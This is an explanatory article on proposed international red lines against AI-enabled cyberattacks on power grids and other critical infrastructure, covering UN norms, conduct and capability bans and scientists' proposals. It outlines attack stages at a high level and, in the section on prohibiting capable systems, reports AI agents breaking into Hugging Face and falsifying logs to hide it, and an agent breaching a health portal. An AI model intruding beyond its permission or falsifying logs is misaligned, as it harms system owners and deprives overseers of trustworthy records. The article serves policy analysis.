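# International red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks against critical systems

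## What an AI cyber red line would prohibit

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a red line is a limit that states agree nobody may cross under any circumstances. An AI cyber red line would prohibit certain AI-enabled attacks on the systems a society depends on, or the AI systems able to carry them out. Scientists, campaigners and some policy analysts want governments to adopt such limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, asks for an international agreement on AI red lines in general by the end of 2026. Supporters of a cyber red line differ on what it should forbid, as the following hypothetical case shows.

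Suppose an AI company finishes training a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) in January and puts it on sale in March. In June a small criminal group opens an account. In October the group runs the model as an agent, which uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The group gives the agent a single goal, to cut off electricity to a region of two million people, and the agent does it without further help. The grid operator needs two days to restore supply.

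Critical infrastructure consists of services whose failure would endanger a society, such as electricity, water, hospitals and banking. Each state draws up its own list. *Cyber Red Lines* (Tennant, Nolan and House, 2024) quotes the American definition, which covers systems and assets so vital that their loss "would have a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. The paper also notes that private firms operate about 90 percent of this infrastructure in the United States, so the direct victim of an attack is usually a company. A critical system is any computer system on which critical infrastructure, or much other software, depends, such as a grid operator's computers.

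Anyone drafting a prohibition on cyberattacks against power grids has to decide what scale of attack it covers. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, estimates that this would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, or roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. If disruption is measured as people multiplied by days without power (the simplest measure, though not necessarily GovAI's), that attack would cause 700 million person-days of disruption, compared with something like 70,000 for the worst attack so far. A hypothetical attack that left two million people without power for two days would cause four million person-days, which is huge by historical standards but small by the standards of some risk assessments.

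### How such an attack proceeds

To get in, the agent must first find a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an intruder break security. It also needs an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw. The vendor may have already issued a repair that the utility never installed. Or the flaw may be a zero-day, one unknown to those who could fix it, so no repair exists.

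To take control of a power grid from one compromised office computer, an intruder has to spread to other machines and accounts, gaining permissions along the way, until they reach the operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers). If a utility separates these computers from its office network, the intruder also has to get past that separation. In January 2026 attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against a Mexican water utility and identified its monitoring interfaces, but failed to breach the operational controls, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak in *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* (2026).

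The intruder can cause the effect only after that crossing, and keeping an outage going is a different problem from causing one. GovAI examined two routes to its catastrophic blackout scenario, physical damage to critical equipment and a cascading failure that the attackers must both trigger and sustain. Neither route had a single narrow technical bottleneck, and the limiting factor appeared to be operational. On that analysis, a model's skill at finding flaws would not by itself make the worst case achievable.

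People can carry out all of these stages without AI, but an agent can do them faster, against more targets at once, and with less need for skilled people.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models met every objective across eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They got from a compromise at the network's perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The test took place in an isolated laboratory, and timing began after the perimeter had been breached, so the figure covers only the middle of an attack and excludes the search for a way in.

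The concern about scale is that AI could help adversaries use the tools they already have faster and more widely, turning manageable intrusions into large-scale crises. This is the thesis of Axios' *The Big One* (2026), for which reporters asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. A group with enough experts to target one utility might use AI agents to target fifty.

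The evidence on skill is more mixed. The security company Frenos, which has a commercial interest in the subject, tested ten models on industrial targets. Yeni Şafak reported that the three best commercial models produced workable attack plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. But the researchers gave the models information about the targets, and the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos said the work did not show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. The invented case, in which criminals set a goal and then wait, therefore assumes a more capable agent than this study demonstrated.

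### Uses and behaviours

Advocates of red lines distinguish limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what AI systems may do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives only its authors' views, illustrates both with surveillance. A red line on uses forbids people to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even though the system could do it. A red line on behaviours requires that the system itself never conduct such surveillance, even if a user instructs it to or it would serve a legitimate task.

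For the power grid, a limit on uses would prohibit anyone from directing an AI system to attack a grid, while a limit on behaviours would prohibit any AI system from breaking into a utility's computers, whoever asks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists "No breaking into computer systems" as a possible behavioural limit, but stresses that listing a limit does not mean recommending it. According to the paper, limits on uses would mostly operate through penalties after a violation, like other rules on human conduct, while limits on behaviours could also impose design requirements before the system is deployed.

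The same event would often cross both lines, but the agent could cross the behavioural line even if nobody had asked for an attack. If a law-abiding firm gave the agent an ordinary task and the agent broke into the utility while carrying it out, it would be hard to say who had used AI to attack the grid. The behavioural line is also difficult to apply to authorised security testing. Utilities hire people to break into their own systems to find weaknesses, and an agent doing that work takes many of the same actions as an intruder. The difference is the owner's permission, which the model may have no reliable way to check.

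A behavioural red line is also far more demanding than it looks. The post on the OECD's site would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line. It concludes that "probably they cannot" do this for today's large language models, because the models' inner workings are opaque and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Developers who fail would have to redesign their systems. A behavioural rule with this burden of proof could therefore keep a model off the market even if the model had never accessed a utility's network.

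A red line specific to cyberattacks has proved difficult to draft. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a closed session in London in December 2025 at which 76 experts discussed red lines. Among the unacceptable risks they raised were AI systems that find and exploit zero-days faster than defenders can respond. But of the two red lines recorded under that heading, one would ban models capable of hidden communication with each other, and the other would limit outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. A separate proposal would forbid AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure without human intervention, a rule that would mainly apply to grid operators who install AI. None of the three plainly forbids what the criminals did in October. The Future Society presents them all as ideas that gathered notable support, not as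 a consensus, so little can be concluded from this gap, but it does show that people can agree on a danger without agreeing on how to word the prohibition.

### The attack, the system and access to it

A rule can cover the attack itself, the AI system capable of carrying it out, or access to that system. In the hypothetical case, a different party breaks each rule, and each violation occurs on a different date.

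A conduct ban prohibits carrying out a kind of attack, whatever tool the attacker uses, so it would apply equally to a team of human hackers who used no AI. The criminals break it in October, either when the agent enters the utility's network or only when the region loses power, depending on the ban's wording.

A capability ban prohibits building or releasing AI systems that can carry out a certain kind of attack. A developer that builds such a system in January and releases it in March breaks the ban in January if it covers building, or in March if it covers only release, whether or not anyone later attacks a grid. On a strict reading, this is true even if the developer meant the system for finding and repairing flaws, because the ban depends on what the system can do.

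Access controls are rules on who may use a capable model, for what purpose and with which safeguards. They bind the provider, the company that gives customers access to the model, which may not be the company that trained it. The provider breaks these rules in June if it opens the group's account without the required checks. If it runs the checks but the criminals deceive it with good forgeries, it may not have broken any rule, even though the attack still goes ahead.

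The June step disappears if the developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The group downloads the model in March and never applies for an account. Any control on access would then have to cover the developer's decision to publish, and so would start to resemble a ban on release.

These three rules only partly match the division into uses and behaviours. A conduct ban is broader than a limit on uses of AI, because it also covers attacks without AI. A capability ban is stricter than a limit on behaviours, because a model that could attack a grid but reliably refused every request to do so would comply with the limit and still violate the ban. Campaign language often doesn't distinguish between the two bans. In a programme note for a meeting of legislators, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes the Global Call as seeking prohibitions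 on what an AI system "may be built or used to do", which could mean either ban or both.

### The older sense of the term

Long before anyone proposed red lines for AI, strategists used the term differently, for one state's warning to another that a certain act will bring retaliation. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, calls this kind of red line "a tripwire for escalation" but considers it a bad metaphor, at least for Russia's war in Ukraine. Tennant and colleagues found little agreement on the term even among specialists, some of whom use it for a threshold that a government defines privately and others for an unequivocal public threat. Their own definition, written to help decide when the US Department of Defense should respond to a cyberattack, sets the line at acts so grievous that international law would generally accept the use of force in reply.

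One state sets a line of that kind to restrain the other side. An AI red line, as campaigners use the term, would be agreed among states and would restrain their own agencies and companies as well. The two senses overlap somewhat, since Tennant and colleagues cite the view that deterrent red lines also work best when both sides accept their terms.

A government might well judge that the hypothetical two-day blackout does not justify force. The attack would then fall in what Tennant and colleagues call the gray zone, where hostile acts may deserve a response but stay below the threshold of armed conflict. A common worry about deterrent red lines is that adversaries will learn to operate just below them. The same blackout could still violate a conduct ban, whether or not anyone thought it justified a military response.

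### Four positions and what divides them

One position is to prohibit attacks on critical systems, whatever the tool, by building on the United Nations norm against damaging critical infrastructure. The think tank interface, however, finds existing norms too ambiguous to guide policymakers. A second position is to prohibit AI systems capable of such attacks, with the burden of proof on developers, as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes for red lines in general. A third would allow such systems but restrict who may use them. A fourth relies on talks, deterrence and defence instead of a prohibition. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals for a hotline and for human control over consequential cyberattacks, while Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, relies on an American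 lead in AI cyber operations, with safeguards.

A government could combine several of these prohibitions, and many of the arguments are about which to rely on most. Those arguments depend on four questions. The first is what counts as a sophisticated attack, since the available definitions compete. The second is what AI systems can now do, both in the laboratory and outside it. The third is whether evidence can distinguish offensive capabilities from defensive ones. If it can't, a capability ban would also remove tools that defenders use. The fourth is whether anyone could detect a violation and punish the right party. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a 2030 scenario in which mass power outages hit the United States, banks, telephones and flights also fail, and the government suspects an attack but cannot say who launched it or why.

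## Prohibiting attacks on critical infrastructure, whatever the tool

A ban on attacking critical infrastructure by any means would not need to define AI. If a hospital loses power, its patients are in the same danger whether intelligence officers, a criminal gang or an AI agent cut the supply. Investigators would not have to show that the attackers used a model or how much of the work it did, and attackers could not avoid the ban by switching tools.

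The ban would also leave defensive research legal, because it covers only attacks. A company could still train a model to find flaws in grid software, work that a capability ban could stop, and a utility could still pay people to break into its own network.

States have already accepted the principle, at least on paper. In 2015 UN members adopted eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, one of which covers attacks on critical infrastructure. The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cyber security, held its first substantive session in July 2026. Brazil's delegate argued that the norms have stayed relevant because their drafters focused "on actions rather than on specific technologies". The quotation comes from the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts that the UN does not treat as official records.

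The drawback is that nobody in the hypothetical blackout breaks a conduct ban until October, seven months after the model went on sale. Before then, the ban can help only by deterring attackers, so a lot depends on how states have behaved under the existing norm.

### The UN norm, clause by clause

Experts from 20 governments drafted the norms, and on 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by their report. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms, and another expert group explained each in more detail. *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure* (Pawlak and Géry, 2024) picks out three that concern critical infrastructure. Under norm 13f, states should not attack it. Under 13g they should protect their own, and under 13h they should respond when another state asks for help with an attack, including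 one that comes from their own territory.

Norm 13f is the one that resembles a conduct ban. It opens with "a State should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" (ICT, for information and communications technology, is the UN's term for anything digital). The words "should not" make it a recommendation, and because it applies to states, it doesn't cover the criminal group in the hypothetical case unless a government knowingly supported the group. A separate norm says that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, so a government that knew about the group and did nothing would go against that norm rather than 13f.

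The next phrase limits the norm to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Read literally, norm 13f covers only acts that some other rule already forbids. Pawlak and Géry point out that an act must both have the specified effects and be unlawful, and they conclude that the norm offers less protection than general international law does. A government accused under the norm can reply that it broke no legal obligation, which shifts the argument to the law, on which governments disagree. The phrase is still useful because without it the norm would condemn attacks that the law of war permits.

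The activity must also be one that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or "otherwise impairs" its use. The word "intentionally" could become a problem with AI. If a state sends an AI agent to copy files from a utility and the agent shuts down a substation by mistake, the state can say that it intended no damage. The grammar leaves it unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to "otherwise impairs".

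There is also no agreed list of critical infrastructure, and some states keep theirs secret. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) gives the example of Germany, where the law designates only some hospitals as critical for cyber security purposes. Somebody who followed the norm and German law to the letter could conclude that disabling a smaller hospital was acceptable, even if patients died. The norm's final words, "to provide services to the public", narrow it further. It might not cover cutting power to an army base if the neighbouring town still had electricity.

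The norms are political commitments, not a treaty that states signed or ratified, and no court or penalty enforces them. This is largely why governments that disagree about new law could all accept them. Cuba's delegate complained to the Global Mechanism that such norms depend on each state's political will, and called them an intermediate step towards binding rules. The American delegate to the same forum opposed any new binding agreement.

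### What binding law adds

Other rules bind states even if they disregard the norms. The principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide for itself, such as its economic or foreign policy. A government that blacked out a neighbour's capital to force the neighbour to leave an alliance would clearly break this rule. A blackout with no demand attached is harder to classify, because lawyers disagree about whether disruption alone amounts to coercion.

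The UN Charter also forbids the threat or use of force. Many governments judge cyber operations by their effects, so one that wrecks a turbine or kills people can count as force, as a bomb would. There is less agreement about an outage that ends when engineers restart the computers. If an operation is grave enough to be an armed attack, the victim may use force in self-defence. How grave an operation is depends heavily on the circumstances. Interface observes that an outage people in Rome could cope with in mild weather might put lives at risk in Kyiv during a hard frost.

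A different body of law applies in war. The parties may attack only military objectives, and they must call off an attack if they expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. Hospitals have special protection, but power stations generally do not, and one that supplies both homes and an air base can be a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the Global Mechanism that recent cyber operations had cut off electricity, water and banking, and that such operations can disable civilian infrastructure without physically damaging it. Governments disagree about whether disabling infrastructure in this way is legally an "attack", which determines whether most of the protections apply.

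According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate asked for clear commitments that critical infrastructure, especially healthcare, energy and water, must stay off-limits in both peace and conflict. This is stronger than norm 13f, which does not prohibit attacks that international law permits. For energy, it would also go beyond the law of war. But a red line must hold under any circumstances, and only a commitment of this kind would do so.

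### Attempts to go further

In September 2015, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington, The New York Times reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing a pledge that neither country would be the first to use cyberattacks to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. During the visit, Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets to benefit its companies, and both welcomed the UN experts' report, but they made no separate pledge on infrastructure.

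In June 2021, a month after a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors and told him they should be off-limits to attack, by cyber or any other means. The list was the American government's own catalogue of critical infrastructure, which covers a good part of the economy, from energy and water to commercial facilities. The two presidents agreed to expert talks, but Putin did not publicly accept the list. The list was closer to the older, deterrent kind of red line than to an agreed ban.

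Others have proposed treaties or declarations. Microsoft called for a Digital Geneva Convention in 2017, and in 2023 the German Council on Foreign Relations suggested that pairs of states promise not to attack selected infrastructure. Russia proposed its own convention the same year. Pawlak and Géry reject the Russian text as an attempt to use international law for political gain, and argue for a treaty confined to critical infrastructure.

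Their proposal includes a ban on conduct, but much of their case is for positive duties. They expect governments to resist binding bans and think governments are more likely to agree to meet security standards, share information and help each other after an attack. These measures could make infrastructure harder to attack even if no hostile state changed its behaviour.

For the prohibition itself, they suggest that drafters could get around the missing definition by listing forbidden effects instead of protected targets, since a list of targets could be read as allowing attacks on everything else. An attack on a wind farm's computers would then be judged by its effects on citizens and businesses. States would still have to agree on which effects to forbid, as the two authors admit, but an effects test would at least deal with the case of the small German hospital. If states chose their own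 lists of targets, they would have some reason not to make them too long, because under a treaty with positive duties each designation costs money. Under an earlier EU directive, most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, whereas Finland identified almost 11,000 and then had to supervise them all.

A treaty would also need a way to settle disputes, especially over who carried out an attack. Pawlak and Géry accept that the states most often linked to hostile operations might refuse to join a treaty that included one, or might try to keep it out of the text. They reply that the International Criminal Court can be useful without universal membership, but the comparison is weak because the ban would be aimed mainly at the states that might refuse to join.

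Interface proposed something that needs no signatures. Its paper sets out seven "red flags", signs that a state's cyber operation outside armed conflict has become irresponsible and deserves a firm response:

- physical harm, injury or death
- widespread psychological harm
- interference in domestic politics
- physical disruption or destruction
- access placed in civilian infrastructure for later disruption
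- preparation of a future battlefield
- loss of control over the operation

Interface developed the list with a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers, focusing particularly on Chinese campaigns, though the views are the author's own. Interface calls the items flags rather than lines because they are meant to guide judgment below the level of armed conflict.

Two of them fill gaps in norm 13f that AI could widen. Under the physical harm flag, the attacker is responsible for the effects regardless of intent, so the agent that shut down a substation by mistake would still raise the flag if somebody died as a result. The loss of control flag covers malware that spreads by itself without a reliable way to stop it, and code that operators produced with generative AI and never reviewed properly. A state that released an agent it could not call back would presumably raise this flag too,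 although the paper does not discuss that case.

The most recent of these proposals addresses AI directly. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written a month before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi, responds to Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as highly effective at finding ways to exploit software. The essay recommends that the United States reaffirm its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commit itself to the same restraint. This is close to the pledge officials discussed in 2015. The essay combines this with other measures, including a pause for defenders to catch up whenever a new model crosses a stated threshold, and makes deeper cooperation depend on measurable changes in China's cyber activity.

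The essay urges Washington to shape the rules while the United States is ahead, but also says that, if nuclear history is a guide, credible talks on control must wait until China has comparable capabilities. A promise not to attack infrastructure may be easier to get from China than a promise about models, because China's own power stations could be attacked whether or not it has caught up.

### Spying, positioning and disruption

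When a government finds a foreign intruder in a utility's network, the intruder may be spying, preparing for a later attack, or starting an attack. The rules for these three cases are very different.

Espionage is mostly tolerated. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that customary law does not prohibit spying as such. A spying operation can still be unlawful because of how the spies carry it out. In the manual's example, an agent violates another country's sovereignty by entering it and using a USB stick to put malware into computers there.

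Norm 13f was written to prevent disruption. On 23 December 2015, the same day that the General Assembly endorsed the experts' report, attackers took remote control of systems at Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, whose power returned within hours. A year later, a second attack used malware built for electrical substations to black out part of Kyiv for around an hour. The United States has since charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. If that account is right, Russia, one of the 20 governments whose experts drafted the norm, deliberately impaired a public service in another country twice within about a year of the norm's endorsement.

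Preparation for a later attack is the hardest case. Volt Typhoon, as Western agencies and companies call it, is a Chinese state-backed group that has entered the networks of American energy, water and other utilities. In February 2024 the security agencies of five countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were positioning themselves to attack American infrastructure "in the event of a major crisis or conflict" (quoted by Pawlak and Géry). But no service had failed, and norm 13f, as worded, does not cover an intruder who neither damages nor impairs anything, even one who only has to give the final command.

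Interface argues that this access should itself count as irresponsible and in some circumstances could amount to an unlawful threat of force. Its evidence of hostile purpose includes the choice of target, since a water utility holds few secrets, and the design of the tools, such as malware made for industrial equipment or functions for wiping data. But the paper is not quite consistent, since it says in one place that outsiders often cannot tell whether an intruder aims at disruption, and in another that disruption is the only possible goal of the intrusions into American infrastructure. The second claim seems too strong, because utilities' networks do contain information that a spy might want, and the access a spy uses to read files may also let them shut systems down.

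States other than China also appear to do this. Interface's examples include malware placed in parts of the Russian power grid to disrupt it under certain conditions connected with election interference. American newspapers have reported that the United States put such tools there. A ban on positioning would therefore require several governments to give up an option they have probably used. It would also be harder to apply than a ban on disruption, because anyone judging a violation would usually have only stolen passwords as evidence and would have to guess the intruder's intentions.

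At the July 2026 session, governments described newer cases. Tonga's delegate said that ransomware had encrypted the country's national health information system in June 2025 and sent its hospitals back to pen and paper. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a criminal group, so norm 13f does not obviously apply. Poland accused Russia's security services of sabotaging water treatment plants and the energy sector, and of keeping access to critical systems for later use. Germany's delegate said that some Russian activities could have caused "catastrophic damage" to electricity networks or hydroelectric dams. The damage Germany described was potential, as it was in the failed attempt on the Mexican water utility.

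Iran's delegate told the same meeting that, during American and Israeli attacks in February 2026, the country had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure, including banks, fuel distribution and industrial control systems. Israel replied that it had acted lawfully in an ongoing armed conflict, and accused Iran of targeting hospitals. Russia rejected the European accusations as fabricated and said that nobody had supplied evidence. These claims, recorded in the United Nations transcript for 21 July, were made in short speeches by governments with an interest in the dispute, so they are weak evidence of what happened. They do show that governments seldom admit to breaking the norm, and instead deny the act, say that the target was lawful or accuse somebody else.

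### Whether a norm that strong states break is worth having

Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, doubts that the people who plan cyber operations care about norms, and says a German think tank's list of preferred rules will make no difference to them. He points out that most known destructive attacks involve a strong state hitting a much weaker one. Examples include the Ukrainian blackouts and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. He argues that strong states launch such attacks when they think they can get away with them, and may even present a cyberattack as the gentler alternative to bombing.

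The Volt Typhoon case shows that victims can also be constrained in how they respond. The United States objects strongly to Chinese hackers in its utilities, but it is also in an on-and-off dispute with China over tariffs, critical minerals and AI technology, and in Uren's view these issues overshadow the hacking. If the United States finds it hard to penalise China, less powerful victims can hardly expect to do better alone.

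He does think governments care about political consequences and the risk of retaliation, so the norm could still influence them. A shared rule can help victims agree that an act deserves punishment. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, which is easier to get when the act breaks a rule that the accused state has itself endorsed at the UN. In 2020 the EU sanctioned a Russian military intelligence unit, partly over the Ukrainian grid attacks. On 13 July 2026 it announced sanctions against people and organisations that it says support Russian cyber operations. A week later its delegate told the Global Mechanism that using such proxies was contrary to the UN norms, including the norm against targeting other states' critical infrastructure.

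Little of this has demonstrably stopped any attacker. The 2020 sanctions came more than three years after the second blackout in Kyiv. France said in July 2026 that Russia's security service, the FSB, had been attacking it for more than ten years, nearly as long as the norm has existed. Interface reasonably hopes that its red flags will become politically binding if victims respond to violations consistently, but so far victims have not done so.

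There are some signs of restraint. Interface knows of no cyber operation that anyone has publicly and directly linked to physical injury or death, and Uren agrees that states have observed this threshold. He also notes that nothing has matched NotPetya, the self-spreading malware that caused damage around the world in 2017. Fear of retaliation could explain both facts even if the norm had no effect. So could the practical difficulty of causing such harm, in which case AI might weaken the restraint by making attacks easier. On this evidence, the norm is worth having as a basis for jointly blaming attackers, but it would be unwise to rely on it to prevent attacks.

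### What states said about AI in 2026

The Global Mechanism would be the most natural place for governments to strengthen the norm. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the mechanism replaces temporary bodies: six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two working groups open to all members. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building. It decides by consensus, so any determined state can block a new rule.

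Delegates raised AI repeatedly at the July session. Canada's delegate cited a warning from five national security agencies that frontier models had shown unprecedented ability to discover vulnerabilities on their own, write exploits for zero-days and coordinate the stages of an attack. France's delegate was more cautious, saying that AI had made attacks faster and easier to scale but had not yet fundamentally changed their nature. He or she also worried about a divide between countries with access to frontier models and those without. Algeria similarly feared that the digital divide could become a security divide. Many of these speeches treated AI as amplifying familiar threats, which fits a rule about conduct better than a rule about models.

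Some governments wanted rules for the models as well. Türkiye proposed that the forum explore voluntary norms and safeguards for "high-capacity AI models" and "responsible access" to the most sensitive capabilities, according to the United Nations transcript for 20 July. China's delegate said the danger from AI was no longer theoretical and suggested global standards for testing the risks of large models. China also objected to leaving the matter to private companies and "small circle" arrangements led by "a certain country". But New Zealand warned against duplicating the UN's other work on AI and wanted the forum to concentrate on what AI means for cyber security.

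Several delegations thought the existing norms were adequate. Colombia said the main problem was putting them into practice, not a shortage of norms, and the Pacific island states wanted all eleven fully implemented before anything else. Another delegation argued that the list should stay open to additions because AI was changing the threats. Brazil saw no conflict between implementing the existing norms and adding new ones, as long as every state could take part in writing them.

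States agreed much less on binding law. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia particularly emphasized legally binding agreements. The American delegate answered that "a legally binding agreement is impossible" while some members were carrying out malicious operations against others, and France's delegate regretted that the states promoting an alternative treaty were also the first to violate the UN Charter. These objections have some force. They also leave supporters of a conduct ban in an odd position, because Western states accuse some of the governments most willing to sign a treaty of breaking the voluntary norm.

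The next chance for progress is modest. The forum's thematic groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). South Africa has asked them to discuss norms 13f, 13g and 13h, and the EU wants to compare experience in protecting hospitals. The groups can recommend action but cannot adopt a ban, and anything they send to the full forum still needs the agreement of Russia, China and the United States.

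## Prohibiting AI systems capable of such attacks

A conduct ban works mainly by deterring attackers with the threat of punishment. In the hypothetical blackout, the model goes on sale in March, and after that anyone with an account can attempt what the criminals do in October. Some of these customers live in countries that do not extradite hackers, some hide too well to be found, and a few do not care what happens to them. A capability ban would not have to deter any of them, because the system they need would not exist or would not be for sale.

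The ban would also bind far fewer parties than a ban on misuse. Only a small number of companies can train a frontier model, and each has offices, bank accounts and a home government that can fine it or stop a project. The people who might misuse the model could number in the millions. Acting before release matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

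A separate argument concerns attacks that nobody intends. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's account, neither breach cut off a public service, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an accidental AI-driven attack could shut down a hospital. The threat of punishment cannot deter an attack that nobody intended. It might make developers more careful, but even a careful developer can misjudge what its agent will do.

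Some supporters of prohibition point to how governments treat other dangerous products. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, note that American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after just a few deaths, and argue that the new AI safety institutes must be prepared to keep unsafe systems off the market in the same way. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, argued that governments should agree in advance which risks are intolerable, because progress might be very fast and the stakes are high. Regulators can pull lawn darts from shops after an accident but can't recall downloaded model weights, so the case for acting before release is stronger for AI. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because defenders use capable models to find flaws before attackers do, and lawn darts have no such protective use.

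### What the two main proposals would forbid

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West draft joint statements. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. One was that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

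The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has no cyber line in its main text. The campaign's answers to frequently asked questions give one as an example, which would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". They add that this includes "at minimum" three things:

- AI-assisted campaigns that let novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords
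- attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure in which AI carries out every stage by itself
- finding and exploiting zero-days consistently faster than defenders can repair them

The campaign says it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It also warns that these answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Signing the Global Call therefore does not mean endorsing this wording or any red line on cyberattacks.

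The two texts differ most in what a developer may do. The Beijing line prohibits any system that is "able" to carry out such attacks. The IDAIS line on power-seeking instead limits behaviour, saying that no system should "take actions" to increase its influence unduly, and the line on self-replication makes an exception for copying that humans approve. The cyber line has no such exception, so a system that attacked only with its owner's permission would still cross it. In the hypothetical case, the developer would break it in January, when training finished. FAR.AI, the research organisation whose project hosted the Beijing meeting, also reads the lines this way. Its *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes them as "prohibiting the development" of such systems. The cyber line does not mention possession, but if no system should have the ability, keeping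 one that does must also be a violation.

Under the Global Call's example, the developer could build the system in January and keep it indefinitely. Whether the March sale breaks the rule depends on what "uncontrolled" means, which the campaign does not define. The term presumably covers publishing the weights but not selling accounts to vetted utilities. That makes the example closer to access controls than to a full capability ban. The wording may well be deliberate, because the same list proposes to prohibit "development and deployment" of self-replicating systems. But the three "at minimum" items describe attacks and abilities, not releases, so it is unclear whether a gang that ran a password-stealing campaign would itself cross the line, or only the company that had released the agent.

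The Beijing line is fairly narrow because it covers only systems that act autonomously. It would allow a model that writes every exploit for an attack, however damaging, so long as a human carries the attack out. The scientists did not say whether a system still acts "autonomously" if a person sets its goal. It presumably does, since otherwise the line would apply only to agents that attack unprompted and would not cover the October blackout. The Global Call's example refers to agents. Its item on infrastructure applies only when the AI is fully autonomous, but its item on stolen passwords applies even when the AI only assists.

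Neither text sets a threshold for harm. "Serious financial losses" could mean the savings of one small company or the $100 billion in GovAI's scenario, and the Beijing line does not require that the victim be critical infrastructure. A model that could rob a mid-sized bank unaided might cross it without being able to disrupt a power station. The Global Call's example is more relevant to critical systems, but it does not specify how long a disruption must last or how many people it must affect. Its zero-day item also depends on how quickly defenders respond, so a model that crosses the line while utilities take months to install patches might no longer cross it once they take days. This is a sensible concern, but a developer could not determine whether it was complying by testing its own model.

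### Military and intelligence systems

Taken literally, "no AI system" includes systems belonging to armies and intelligence services, but the enforcement measures in the Beijing statement are aimed at companies. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets. These measures are poorly suited to an intelligence service, which sells nothing and works for the government that keeps the register.

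The Global Call's example restricts states even less, because a state service that builds an attack agent for its own use has not released it. The service could then use the agent to cut power to a rival's capital without crossing this red line, although it would violate a conduct ban.

Governments have been reluctant to accept international limits on their own military AI, even limits they agree with. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A year later the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia,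 Britain and France among the nine states that voted against it. A government may vote against a resolution for reasons unrelated to its main demand, so these votes do not show that the four oppose human control. But a secret cyber weapon is much easier to hide than a change in nuclear command, and more useful from day to day, so they seem unlikely to give one up under a text like the Beijing statement.

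### How the scientists' position changed

In September 2024 the scientists met in Venice to work on enforcement. They kept the prohibition and made the developers' duty more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* requires developers to convince their own governments that no system they build or deploy will cross red lines like those set in Beijing.

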